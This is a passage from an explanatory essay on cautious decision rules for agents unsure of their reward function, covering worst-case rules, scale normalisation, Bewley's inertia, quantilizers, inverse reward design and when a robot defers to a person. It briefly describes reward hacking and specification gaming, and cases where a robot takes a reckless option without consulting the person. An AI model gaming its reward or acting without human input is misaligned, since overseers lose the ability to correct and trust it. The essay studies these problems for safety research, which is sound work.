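A defender could say that the agent should apply the rule once, to whole plans, and then stick to the best one. Buying the ticket in either case is worth 0.15 at every probability, so the agent would adopt that plan. This avoids the loss, but after the toss the agent must make a purchase that the rule would forbid if applied afresh.

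Pettigrew and colleagues show that the rule can conflict with itself when an agent is unsure which decision it will face. Suppose we lower the sure payment in their example from £10 to £9. The agent then chooses between £9 and a £20 bet, which is against X in one decision and on X in the other. The bet's lowest expected value is £6 in each decision, so a worst-case agent takes the £9 in both. As a strategy, taking the £9 in both decisions is worth £9, while taking the bet in both is worth £10 at either probability of X. If the agent applies the rule to strategies, it must therefore reject the choices that the rule requires when it considers each decision separately.

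Attending only to the lowest value can also make an agent give up a lot for a tiny gain in security. The rule selects Bradley's almost dominated bet on ten heads in a row because of its penny bonus. Likewise, an agent choosing between P and a sure 4.1 takes the 4.1. Compared with choosing P, the agent gains 0.1 if R2 is right, but loses 7.9 if R1 is right and 3.9 if R3 is. Without the bonus, Bradley's two bets have the same lowest value, so the rule permits even the dominated one unless the agent removes dominated options first.

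### When every option looks catastrophic

The critics complain that every option looks catastrophic under some member of a wide set. This happens in the table if the agent adds a reward function R4 that gives all four options −1,000. Every option then has the same lowest value, so the rule permits them all, including Bold. R4 doesn't favour any option, but adding it means the ranking no longer reflects the differences that made the agent cautious.

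A different R4 can make the rule select Bold.

| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | −100 | −100 | 50 | 0 | −100 |
| P | 12 | 4 | 8 | −150 | −150 |
| Q | 4 | 12 | 8 | −150 | −150 |
| Steady | 7 | 7 | 7 | −150 | −150 |

Bold now has the highest worst case, so the worst-case agent must take it. Under E-admissibility, the agent could still have chosen P or Q. One extreme reward function can therefore do more damage under the worst-case rule, because it can force a reckless choice that E-admissibility would only permit. The trap experiment would have had a similar problem if the agent had also considered worlds where the worse-paying arm was trapped. Either arm could then have led to a catastrophe, so the possible traps would no longer have given the agent a clear reason to prefer one arm.

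Gilboa and colleagues accept that the rule is extreme if the set contains every probability that the hard evidence leaves open, but they reply that an agent can choose by a smaller set. They add that what counts as hard evidence is itself partly subjective, like the significance level in a statistical test. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule also lets an agent leave out probability functions it considers unreliable. On either proposal, the agent would need a reason to leave out R4, and the worst-case rule doesn't provide one.

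Gilboa and colleagues also point out that the 1989 theory derives its set of probabilities from the agent's preferences, and this set need not match any that the agent was given. If an agent doesn't treat every option as a catastrophe, the set that represents its preferences won't make every option look like one. This answers the objection when we use the theory to describe an agent whose preferences we already know. It helps less when an agent starts with a list of candidate reward functions and has to work out what to prefer.

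Another response is to soften the rule. Bradley discusses a family of rules, based on a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, that score each option by

α·(lowest value) + (1 − α)·(highest value),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the worst case counts. With the original three candidates, Bold scores 50 − 150α, P and Q score 12 − 8α, and Steady scores 7. The agent takes Bold if α is below about 0.27, P or Q if it is between 0.27 and 0.625, and Steady if it is higher. With the R4 in the table above, though, Bold has both the highest best case and the highest worst case, so the agent takes it whatever α is.

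## Why caution needs a common scale

The worst-case rule compares scores under different reward functions, so it needs them to share a scale. The preferences behind the reward functions don't supply one. Levi notes that a utility function representing a ranking of lotteries is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. In other words, we can multiply a reward function R by any positive number a and add any number b, so that

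R′(x) = a·R(x) + b,

and R′ will rank every option and every lottery exactly as R does. A lottery's expected value under R′ is a times its expected value under R, plus b. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit works the same way. The numbers change, but hotter days still have higher numbers.

### What E-admissibility ignores

E-admissibility gives the same answer however we rescale or shift the reward functions. With a bare list of candidates this is obvious, because the rule only looks for the highest score in each column. It also holds when the set includes every weighting. Suppose we replace each Ri with ai·Ri + bi. Under weights w1, w2 and w3, option x is then worth

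w1·a1·R1(x) + w2·a2·R2(x) + w3·a3·R3(x) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every option, so it can't affect which one is best. Dividing the rest by w1·a1 + w2·a2 + w3·a3 gives a weighted average of the original reward functions, in which Ri has the weight

vi = wi·ai / (w1·a1 + w2·a2 + w3·a3).

Every weighting of the new functions therefore matches a weighting of the old ones, and vice versa, so rescaling doesn't change which options are best under at least one weighting. If we multiply R3 by 10, the weight R3 needs to make Bold best falls from 0.72 to about 0.20 (with the rest split equally), but the rule permits Bold either way. If we restrict the set of weightings, however, rescaling can change which options are permitted. For example, capping R3's weight at 0.7 excludes Bold on the original numbers but not on the new ones.

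The invariance has a cost, which shows up if we divide R1 and R2 by 100 and then add 10 to each.

| Option | R1, rescaled | R2, rescaled | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 9 | 9 | 50 |
| P | 10.12 | 10.04 | 8 |
| Q | 10.04 | 10.12 | 8 |
| Steady | 10.07 | 10.07 | 7 |

Bold now looks attractive, because it loses about one point if R1 or R2 is right and gains at least 42 if R3 is. Yet the rankings of options and their lotteries in each column are the same as before, so a rule that ignores scale must treat Bold the same way in both tables, even though its losses are large in the first and small in the second. Bold is still reckless in the sense used here, but without a common scale the agent can't weigh its shortfall under R1 against its gain under R3.

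### How the cautious rules respond

If we add 200 to R1 and R2, the worst-case rule switches from Steady to Bold. Bold's scores become 100, 100 and 50, so its lowest value is 50, while P and Q have a lowest value of 8 and Steady has 7. Adding anything between 3 and 108 makes the agent choose P or Q, and adding more than 108 makes it choose Bold.

Multiplication alone can't make the agent switch to Bold in this table, because Bold's scores of −100 stay negative and the other options' scores stay positive. But multiplying R2 by 10 raises P's lowest score to 8, so the agent chooses P instead of Steady.

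Minimax regret is a cautious rule that doesn't depend on the constants. The regret of an option under a reward function is how far it falls short of the best option on the menu under that same function. An option's largest regret is

r(x) = max over R in C of [max over y in M of R(y) − R(x)],

and the agent chooses the option for which r is smallest.

| Option | Regret under R1 | Under R2 | Under R3 | Largest | Largest if R3 is multiplied by 10 |
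|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 112 | 112 | 0 | 112 | 112 |
| P | 0 | 8 | 42 | 42 | 420 |
| Q | 8 | 0 | 42 | 42 | 420 |
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 43 | 43 | 430 |

With the original numbers, the agent takes P or Q. Adding 200 to every score in a column leaves the regrets unchanged, because the best score rises by as much as the others. But multiplying R3 by 10 multiplies its regrets by 10, and the agent switches to Bold.

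Bradley thinks minimax regret deserves more attention, partly because it rejects the almost dominated bet on ten heads in a row. With a penny bonus, that bet has a largest regret of about 69p, compared with 1p for the one-head bet. The rule also never selects a dominated option, but Bradley finds that its choices can depend on options the agent doesn't take. In the table, an agent choosing between P and Steady takes P, because its largest regret is 3 and Steady's is 5. If Q is also available, P's largest regret rises to 8 and the agent takes Steady. If Bold is available too, the agent takes P or Q.

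Even when the scale is settled, minimax regret does not always exclude Bold. If Bold were worth 150 under R3, the maximum regret would be 142 for P and 112 for Bold, so the agent would choose Bold.

Averaging with fixed weights is sensitive to scale in the same way as minimax regret. Adding a constant to one reward function changes every option's average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but multiplying the function can. With equal weights, multiplying R3 by 10 raises Bold's average from −50 to 100, while those of P and Q rise only to 32 and Steady's to 28.

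### Comparing levels and comparing units

Economists face the same problem when they try to combine the welfare of different people. Each person has a welfare function, but we can't tell from a person's own preferences how their welfare compares with anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits Amartya Sen with a framework, published in 1970, for stating which comparisons a rule relies on. The two relevant kinds are level comparisons, which rank one person's welfare in one situation against another person's welfare in the same or a different situation, and unit comparisons, which measure one person's gain from a change relative to another person's gain or loss.

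Maximin ranks social arrangements by the welfare of the worst-off person, so it needs welfare levels to be comparable between people, whereas the utilitarian sum needs only comparable units. Under unit comparability, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) define it in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, we may add a different constant to each person's welfare function, but we must multiply all the functions by the same positive number. We can then meaningfully compare one person's gain with another's loss, but not their welfare levels.

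If we replace people with reward functions, maximin becomes the worst-case rule, which needs comparable levels. Rules based on averages or regrets need comparable units. An agent might be able to make one kind of comparison but not the other. For instance, it might know that a metre of detour matters equally under R1 and R3 without knowing whether any outcome under R1 is as good as some outcome under R3.

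An agent that can make neither comparison will have difficulty ranking all its options. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no rule for turning any set of individual rankings into a social ranking of three or more alternatives can meet three modest conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two alternatives only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't let one person's strict preferences always prevail. Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explains that the result still holds if the rule can use each person's welfare numbers but can't compare them between people. Comparing levels between people, even without comparing units, is enough to avoid this result.

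For an agent with several reward functions, the theorem means that if a complete ranking meets the other conditions and needs no common scale, it must always follow the strict preferences of a single reward function. If that function is R3, the agent takes Bold. E-admissibility avoids this result because it doesn't rank the options.

A rough scale may be enough, though. In Sen's example, we can accept that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't convert everyone's welfare into exact common units. Sen calls this partial comparability. In the table, minimax regret rejects Bold if the right multiplier for R3 is below 112/42, or about 2.67, and the equal-weight average rejects it if the multiplier is below 216/42, or about 5.14. So an agent confident that a point of R3 is worth at most two points of R1 or R2 can reject Bold by either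 rule.

### A robot that meets lava

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran into the problem of scale when they tried to make a robot cautious about its reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) notes that engineers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass, dirt and targets, and never considers lava. Her reward function therefore doesn't penalise lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through lava.

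Their robot treats the written reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a given function if the function leads to good behaviour, by her own standards, on the training map:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward of the resulting behaviour in training).

The number β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. The robot combines this formula with starting probabilities for the true reward to get a probability for each possible true reward function. The training map has no lava, so a function that penalises lava heavily explains what Alice wrote as well as one that ignores lava. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava while it learns about grass and dirt.

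To use this uncertainty, the robot draws a sample of reward functions and plans for the worst of them. The researchers tested it in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. They recorded how often the robot's path crossed lava, and did the same for a robot that maximised the written reward. In the simplest version, the cautious robot could identify each type of terrain, and it avoided the lava that the other robot drove through. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one read as a target and the other as grass. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

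In a harder version, the robot received 50 numerical readings for each square and no label for lava. The cautious robot still largely avoided lava when the written reward was a function of the raw readings. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, because it could classify a lava square as a target.

In an appendix to the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the worst-case planner can't use the sampled reward functions as they stand. Each function multiplies the features of a path by a set of weights, and the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions, and we shift the features so that the second action scores zero under every reward function. The worst-case planner will then choose the second action unless the first is better under every sampled function.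 They conclude that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative", and that the planner needs a reference point.

In the table, the agent's choice depends on that reference point. If we shift each column so that Steady scores zero, the lowest values are −107 for Bold, −3 for P and Q, and 0 for Steady, so the worst-case rule selects Steady. If we set Bold to zero instead, the lowest values are 0 for Bold, −42 for P and Q, and −43 for Steady, so the rule selects Bold. Since no option dominates another, we can make the rule select any of the four by setting that option to zero.

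The researchers tried three reference points. The first was the robot's starting position, so a robot in serious doubt would tend to stay where it was. The second was the average features of the robot's path in training, which led an uncertain robot to imitate its behaviour there. The third was a measure of the total reward available on the map under each reward function, so the planner favoured paths that compared well with the alternatives. The second worked best in preliminary tests. The researchers suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the right reference point to vary with the situation. With the second reference point, part of the robot's caution came from the assumption that its behaviour in training was acceptable.

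They also found that taking the worst case separately for each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path. With a single worst case for the path, one of the sampled functions has to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. They note that risk-averse planning still has a limitation, because a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Rejecting Bold when R3 is right forgoes a gain in a similar way.

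A reference point fixes a reward function's additive constant but not its multiplier. The size of one reward function relative to another then depends on the robot's starting probabilities and its model of the designer. The digit-reading agents had less of this problem because all their networks learned from the same recorded rewards and so shared a scale. Alice's robot never observes a true reward and has only her written function as evidence.

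Later work on reward design has handled the constant in different ways. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each training environment, combines them into a single probability distribution over reward functions, and plans with the average. Averaging makes the constants drop out, but the units still matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had decided against averaging because it ignores the uncertainty their method was meant to capture. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) returns to risk-averse planning. The methods it lists include maximising the worst-case reward and comparing each state's reward with the reward of some baseline features.

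### Converting values into money

Another solution is to convert every reward function's values into something that all of them value, such as money. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, developed this idea for an agent that has a set of utility functions for money and is choosing among lotteries with money prizes. For each utility function v, the agent finds the lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum that v ranks equal to the lottery. It then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums:

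V(p) = lowest value of c(p, v) across the set, where v(c(p, v)) = the expected utility of p under v.

An agent is offered an even chance of $0 or $100. It has two utility functions, one equal to the amount of money and the other to its square root. The first gives an expected utility of 50 and a certainty equivalent of $50. The second gives an expected utility of 5 and a certainty equivalent of $25, since the square root of 25 is 5. If the agent is cautious and goes by the lower certainty equivalent, the lottery is worth $25 to it, and it would rather have a sure $30. Multiplying the second utility function by 100 raises its expected utility to 500 but leaves the certainty equivalent at $25, because 100 times the square root of 25 is also 500.

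An agent that compared the lowest expected utilities would change its choice after the multiplication. On the original scale, the lottery's lowest expected utility is 5 and the sure $30's is about 5.5, so the agent takes the $30. After the multiplication, the lottery's is 50 and the sure $30's is 30, so the agent takes the lottery.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues wanted to explain why people are drawn to sure things. In a well-known experiment, most people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, even though the second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. On their account, the agent is cautious about lotteries but has no reason to be cautious about a sure $3,000, which is worth $3,000 under every utility function. They also prove a counterpart of the theorem based on the Caution axiom. If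 an agent can't compare some lotteries and follows the maxim "when in doubt, go with certainty", it will value each lottery by its lowest certainty equivalent. The caution comes from this maxim, while converting to money only provides the common scale.

In the 2015 model, every utility function assigns higher utility to more money, and the functions differ only in the risk attitudes they represent. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, extend the method to goods, whose value the agent may also be unsure of. Their example is an agent that can't decide whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. When buying, the worst case is that the mug is worth $1, so the agent will pay at most $1. When selling, the worst case is that the mug is worth $2, so the agent asks for at least $2. This reproduces the endowment effect, the common finding that people demand more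 to give up an object than they would pay to get it. They explain that using money equivalents avoids "comparisons across utilities, for which normalizations matter".

Suppose that in the table, zero in each column stands for receiving nothing, and a dollar is worth one point under R1 and R2 and ten points under R3. In dollars, Bold is worth −100, −100 and 5, P is worth 12, 4 and 0.80, and Steady is worth 7, 7 and 0.70. The agent takes P or Q, because their lowest value, 80 cents, is higher than any other option's. If we multiply R3 by 10, a dollar is worth 100 points under R3, so the dollar amounts stay the same. They also stay the same if we add a constant, because the value of receiving nothing changes by the same amount. The choice now depends on how much a dollar is worth under each reward function, which is a real feature of the preferences that function represents.

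The method requires that enough money can make up for any difference between options. The 2024 paper requires that, for any two bundles of goods, there is a sum of money that works for every utility function in the set. Adding the sum to the first bundle must make it at least as good as the second, and subtracting the sum from the first must make it no better than the second. The condition fails if one reward function assigns no value to money, or if it ranks some harm as so bad that no payment can offset it. It also fails for Alice's robot if its reward functions depend only on terrain.

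Even when the condition holds, the choice of currency can change which option the agent takes. Suppose the agent that is unsure about the mug can have either the mug or $1.50. Measured in money, the mug may be worth as little as $1, so the agent takes the $1.50. Measured in mugs, the $1.50 may be worth as little as three quarters of a mug, so it takes the mug. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that another good could replace money without changing anything only if its exchange rate with money is certain, as with dollars and euros. An agent with several reward functions therefore needs a reason to choose one currency over another. If it uses money, modest harms will equal huge sums under a reward function that gives money little value, and that function will often determine the worst case.

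### Giving every reward function the same range

If no common currency exists, the agent can normalise the reward functions by range, rescaling each one so that the worst option on the menu scores 0 and the best scores 1. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) also set the worst prize to 0 and the best to 1, but only to make their set of utility functions easier to identify, since certainty equivalents don't depend on this scaling. Under the other cautious rules, the choice depends on the normalisation.

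| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 | Lowest value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| P | 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.93 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Steady | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

The worst-case rule, minimax regret and the equal-weight average now all select P or Q, the first two by a narrow margin. R1 and R2 originally had a range of 112 and R3 a range of 43, so normalising multiplies R3 by about 2.60 relative to the others. Minimax regret would switch to Bold at 2.67. Steady had the highest worst case before normalising, but it now ties with Bold for the lowest because it comes last under R3 by a single point.

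The result also depends on options that the agent doesn't choose. If Steady is no longer available, P and Q come last under R3 and score 0 there. All three remaining options then have a lowest value of 0 and a largest regret of 1, so the worst-case rule and minimax regret both permit Bold. Adding an option can have a worse effect than removing one. Suppose the menu also includes Wreck, which is worth −10,000 under R1 and R2 and 51 under R3. Bold's −100s are small by comparison, and its normalised scores become 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. All three rules then select Bold, though none of them would without the normalisation. Removing dominated options first doesn't help, because Wreck is best under R3. Normalising avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on those two.

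The agent could instead fix each range using every option it might ever face, so that the scale doesn't change with the menu. It would then need to know the best and worst of those options under each reward function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar way to compare people's welfare, which puts everyone's most preferred alternative at one level and everyone's least preferred at another. This creates problems, according to the encyclopedia, with expensive tastes and with preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances. For reward functions, the problem is that the whole decision may matter very little under some of them. If R3's scores were 0.5 for Bold, 0.08 for P and Q, and 0.07 for Steady, on a scale shared with R1 and R2, very little would be at stake under R3. Normalising would still turn those scores into the same column as before, with Bold at 1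 and Steady at 0.

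## Requiring agreement before leaving a safe default

An agent with no common scale can still be cautious if it starts from a default, an option that it keeps unless it has a good enough reason to leave. The test for leaving is unanimity. If d is the default, the agent may replace it with x only when

R(x) > R(d) for every R in C.

With Steady as the default, P fails because it scores 4 under R2, while Steady scores 7. Q fails under R1 by the same margin, and Bold fails under both, so the agent keeps Steady.

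The test depends only on whether R(x) − R(d) is positive for each reward function, so multiplying R3 by 10 or adding 200 to R1 doesn't change the result. Adding weighted averages of the reward functions to the set doesn't change it either, which is also true under maximality.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* sets this kind of test beside its opposite. With reward functions in place of probabilities, the two ways to count x as at least as good as y are

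*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) defines a weak preference for x over y as unanimous if the minimum over R in C of [R(x) − R(y)] ≥ 0, and as justifiable if the maximum over R in C of [R(x) − R(y)] ≥ 0.

The unanimous test counts one option as at least as good as another only if it is so under every candidate, while the justifiable test requires this under just one. The justifiable relation therefore ranks every pair, including those the unanimous relation leaves unranked, but unlike the unanimous relation it isn't transitive. For example, P is justifiably as good as Steady because of R1, and Steady is justifiably as good as an option worth 13, 5 and 9 because of R2, but P isn't justifiably as good as that option, which beats it under all three candidates.

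If the agent adds a candidate to its set, an option that failed the unanimity test still fails, and one that passed may now fail. Greater doubt can therefore rule out departures from the safe default but cannot permit new ones, which is the opposite of its effect under E-admissibility. Adding R3, for example, can never permit the agent to leave Steady for Bold.

### Bewley's inertia assumption

The economist Truman Bewley made this test part of a theory of choice that he first circulated in 1986. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002) starts from Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley dropped the requirement that an agent can compare every pair of gambles, so the agent has a set of probabilities and prefers one gamble to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every one of them.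 Others had studied such preferences, but Bewley added an assumption about what the agent does when it has no preference, and he could find nobody who had already stated or defended it.

He states two assumptions about behaviour. In them, one plan dominates another if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

Maximality: the agent follows a plan that no other plan dominates.

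Inertia means that an agent surprised by a new decision problem changes its plan only if the new plan dominates the old one in that problem.

The default is therefore whatever the agent was already planning to do, which may be quite different from doing nothing.

Maximality alone gives the default no special status. It permits all four options in the table, so an agent that already has Steady could swap it for Bold. Bewley notes that without inertia, choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary. Inertia alone isn't enough either, since it limits when the agent may move but never requires a move. Suppose the default is worth 3 under every candidate. P, Q and Steady are each better than the default under every candidate, but Bold is not. Maximality then requires the agent to leave the default, inertia rules out Bold, and neither determines which of the other three the agent takes.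 Whichever it takes becomes the new default. Every later move must also raise the agent's value under every candidate, so no series of moves can return it to an option it gave up or take it to Bold.

Inertia also helps the agent follow through on the coin toss between P and Q. The toss is worth 8 under every candidate, so it beats Steady, but an agent without inertia might go back to Steady after P comes up. An agent with inertia now has P as its plan and carries on with it, because Steady doesn't beat P under R1.

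Inertia is a separate premise, like the Caution axiom behind the worst-case rule. Bewley calls it "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality" and concedes that an agent could just as rationally choose a plan it can't compare with its starting point.

Bewley also gives a case in which inertia is harmful. Someone borrows money now and will repay it from a future income that may be low or high. The chance of a low income is somewhere between 1/6 and 1/3, and insurance against it may come on the market later. If the borrower ignores this possibility and the insurance then appears, buying it is worse than not buying it when the chance is 1/6, so a borrower who follows inertia refuses. But the borrower could have planned to borrow slightly more and, if insurance became available, to use it to cover the extra debt in the bad case. That plan is better at every probability in the range,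 however unlikely the insurance was to appear. An agent that applies the unanimity test to each offer as it arrives can therefore miss plans that, judged in advance, were better under every candidate probability. Bewley answers that nobody can plan a whole life ahead, and that a sensible person with limited foresight might well show inertia.

### When the default is reckless

If Bold is the default, the agent keeps it, because R3 ranks every other option at least 42 points lower and so none of them passes the test. Adding 97 candidates that rank Bold last would not change this, since R3 alone can block every switch away from Bold. R3 therefore makes Bold compulsory under this rule, whereas it only made Bold permissible under E-admissibility.

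A worst-case agent would leave Bold at once, and Bewley draws a similar contrast over insurance. If an owner has between a 1% and a 10% chance of losing 100, the expected loss without insurance is between 1 and 10. Insurance against the loss costs 5. An owner with inertia who starts uninsured stays uninsured, because at 1% the insurance costs more than it saves. One who starts insured stays insured, because at 10% it saves more than it costs. A worst-case owner chooses insurance wherever they start, since a sure loss of 5 is better than an expected loss of 10. Bewley thinks his theory is stronger because it can explain why people fail to insure against losses whose probability is unclear, but this is probably a weakness for someone looking for a rule that makes agents safe.

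The caution in the Steady example therefore came from choosing Steady as the default. Something outside the unanimity test had to identify Steady as tolerable under every candidate, and the test would have made a bad default just as hard to leave. It also isn't always obvious what the default is. For the driver of a moving car, carrying on as planned and doing nothing are different acts, and neither is necessarily safe.

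### Vetoes and the cost of staying put

Even with a good default, the test can leave an agent stuck with it. Suppose a new option is worth 1,000 under R1 and R2 and 6.99 under R3. Under R3, that is a hundredth of a point less than Steady, so the agent turns it down. Like E-admissibility, the test never compares the sizes of gains and losses across candidates, so a small loss under one candidate rules out an option just as a large loss would.

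A candidate that gives every option the same number also blocks every move, because under it no option is strictly better than the default. The agent can avoid this by leaving the default whenever no candidate ranks the new option lower and at least one ranks it higher. But a candidate that ranks the new option even slightly lower still blocks the move, and the more candidates the agent considers, the more likely it is that one of them will.

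Staying with the default can also do harm. Suppose the default is to wait while a fire spreads, and waiting is worth −50 under R1 and R2 but 20 under R3. P is better than waiting by 62 points under R1 and 54 under R2, but 12 points worse under R3. Q and Steady are also worse than waiting under R3, and Bold is worse under R1 and R2, so the agent waits. If the agent can randomise, it could use a lottery that selects Bold 40% of the time and otherwise P or Q with equal chances. This lottery is worth about −35 under R1 and R2 and about 25 under R3, so it beats waiting under every candidate, but it is hardly cautious.

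### Staying close to a trusted distribution

An agent can depart from its default by degrees if the default is a range of behaviour instead of a single option. Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that the agent starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. The agent ranks the actions by a reward function, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that part in proportion to the original probabilities.

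Write B(a) for the chance that the base distribution gives to action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's chance. Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and scaling it back up to a total of 1 multiplies each chance by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under B)/q.

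Nobody has to know the cost function, because the bound holds for all of them. The costs don't have to be on a common scale either, because doubling the cost doubles both sides of the bound. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected reward.

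Suppose Bold has a probability of 1% under the base distribution, and P, Q and Steady have 33% each. The agent ranks the options by R3. Bold has a hidden cost of 100, and the others have none.

| Fraction q | Chance of Bold | Average score under R3 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base itself) | 1% | 8.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 12.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 50 | 100 |

The cost reaches its limit in each row because R3 ranks the costly option first. The guarantee depends on how far the base distribution can be trusted. If the base distribution never selected Bold, the quantilizer would never select it at any q, however highly R3 ranked it, but if the base selected Bold 10% of the time, the quantilizer with q at 0.1 would always select it.

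*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. The last two rows of the table show how that could happen. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says nobody knows how to write the distribution down explicitly, and suggests training a model on human actions instead. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If an agent with q at 0.1 makes ten choices, it can make some sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as the base distribution would, which matters if the harm comes from the whole sequence. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

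The bound also assumes that the hidden part of the reward can only do harm, or at least has a ceiling. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gave an example without a harm-only hidden reward, in which half of the base distribution's actions carry a hidden loss of 1,000 and half a hidden gain of 1,000. The base distribution looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer with q at 0.5 might keep only the losing half. Carey proved that if hidden rewards have neither a ceiling nor a floor, only copying the base distribution exactly has any guarantee.

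Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a written reward that differed from the true score. In pinball, for example, the written reward was the in-game score, while the true score took off points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The base distribution was a set of recorded human attempts. In all three tasks the quantilizers had a better true score than agents trained to maximise the written reward. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 was clearly better at making a simulated figure hop forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The guarantee covered only pinball, one of the tasks where they did worse than imitation, so the theory predicted the results poorly.

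Developers of large AI models use a looser version of the idea when they penalise a model in training for drifting from a trusted reference policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes limits on this drift as a central defence against reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its written reward without doing what its designers want. *MONA* (2025) objects that distance from the initial policy doesn't directly track how dangerous an action is. A penalty is also weaker than a cap, because a large enough written reward can outweigh it. Carey points out that when this happens, a method that adds an imitation term to the reward can have unlimited losses.

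### Asking a person

If the agent acts for someone else, it may be able to ask that person before leaving the default. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) worked out when asking is the best choice. In their model, a robot has found a new act that might improve on what a person would otherwise do. It can carry out the act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then decides whether the act goes ahead. The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility, which it must learn from her past choices.

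If the person never makes mistakes, deferring gives her whichever of the two acts is better for her. Suppose the new act is P, the existing one is Steady, and the robot considers R1 and R2 equally likely. P is worth 8 on average, and Steady is worth 7. A person who knows which candidate is right would accept P under R1 and keep Steady under R2, so deferring is worth 9.5. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is always optimal for an uncertain robot. A robot that already knows her utility can do as well by acting alone.

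If the person makes mistakes, whether the robot should defer to her depends on how uncertain it is about her utility. A robot that is certain of her utility never does best by deferring, because she can only introduce errors. An uncertain robot should defer if it gains more from her knowledge than it loses from her mistakes. In the example, it should defer as long as she picks the worse act less than 37.5% of the time. When Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with a person who chose noisily, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred.

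Asking may also take the person time or effort. If it does, a robot that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit is at least as large as this burden, which in the example can be at most 1.5.

These results are for a person with a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who has several and can't always rank two acts. They assume that she keeps the existing act unless the new one is better, which is the unanimity test with her current act as the default. Their result for this case is weaker. If she makes no mistakes, deferring is "never dominated", so the robot may defer but doesn't have to. Suppose she holds R1, R2 and R3 at once and the robot has found Bold. If it defers, she keeps Steady, worth 7 under each. If it acts alone, she gets −100, −100 and 50. Neither outcome dominates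 the other, so a robot that follows maximality may carry out Bold without asking her.

E-admissibility can even forbid asking. In the earlier case where exactly one candidate is right, suppose the person knows which, can choose any option in the table, and asking her reduces the reward by 0.1. Asking is then worth 11.9 under R1, 11.9 under R2 and 49.9 under R3. If the set contains only the candidates themselves, asking is never best, because P, Q and Bold each beat it by 0.1 under one reward function. The rule then permits only what an agent certain of one reward function would choose, and such an agent gains nothing by asking. If the set also includes the weighted averages, the rule permits asking, but it still permits Bold.

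The unanimity test does better here if Steady is the default. Asking beats Steady by at least 4.9 points under every candidate, while P, Q and Bold still fail, so Bewley's two assumptions together require the agent to ask. This result depends on the person answering reliably. If they mistakenly picked Bold 5% of the time when R1 was right, asking would be worth only about 6.3 under R1, and the agent would keep Steady. If Bold is the default, asking fails the test even when the person is never wrong, because under R3 the agent would lose 0.1 points by asking and then choose Bold anyway.

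## Weighting the reward functions or removing some

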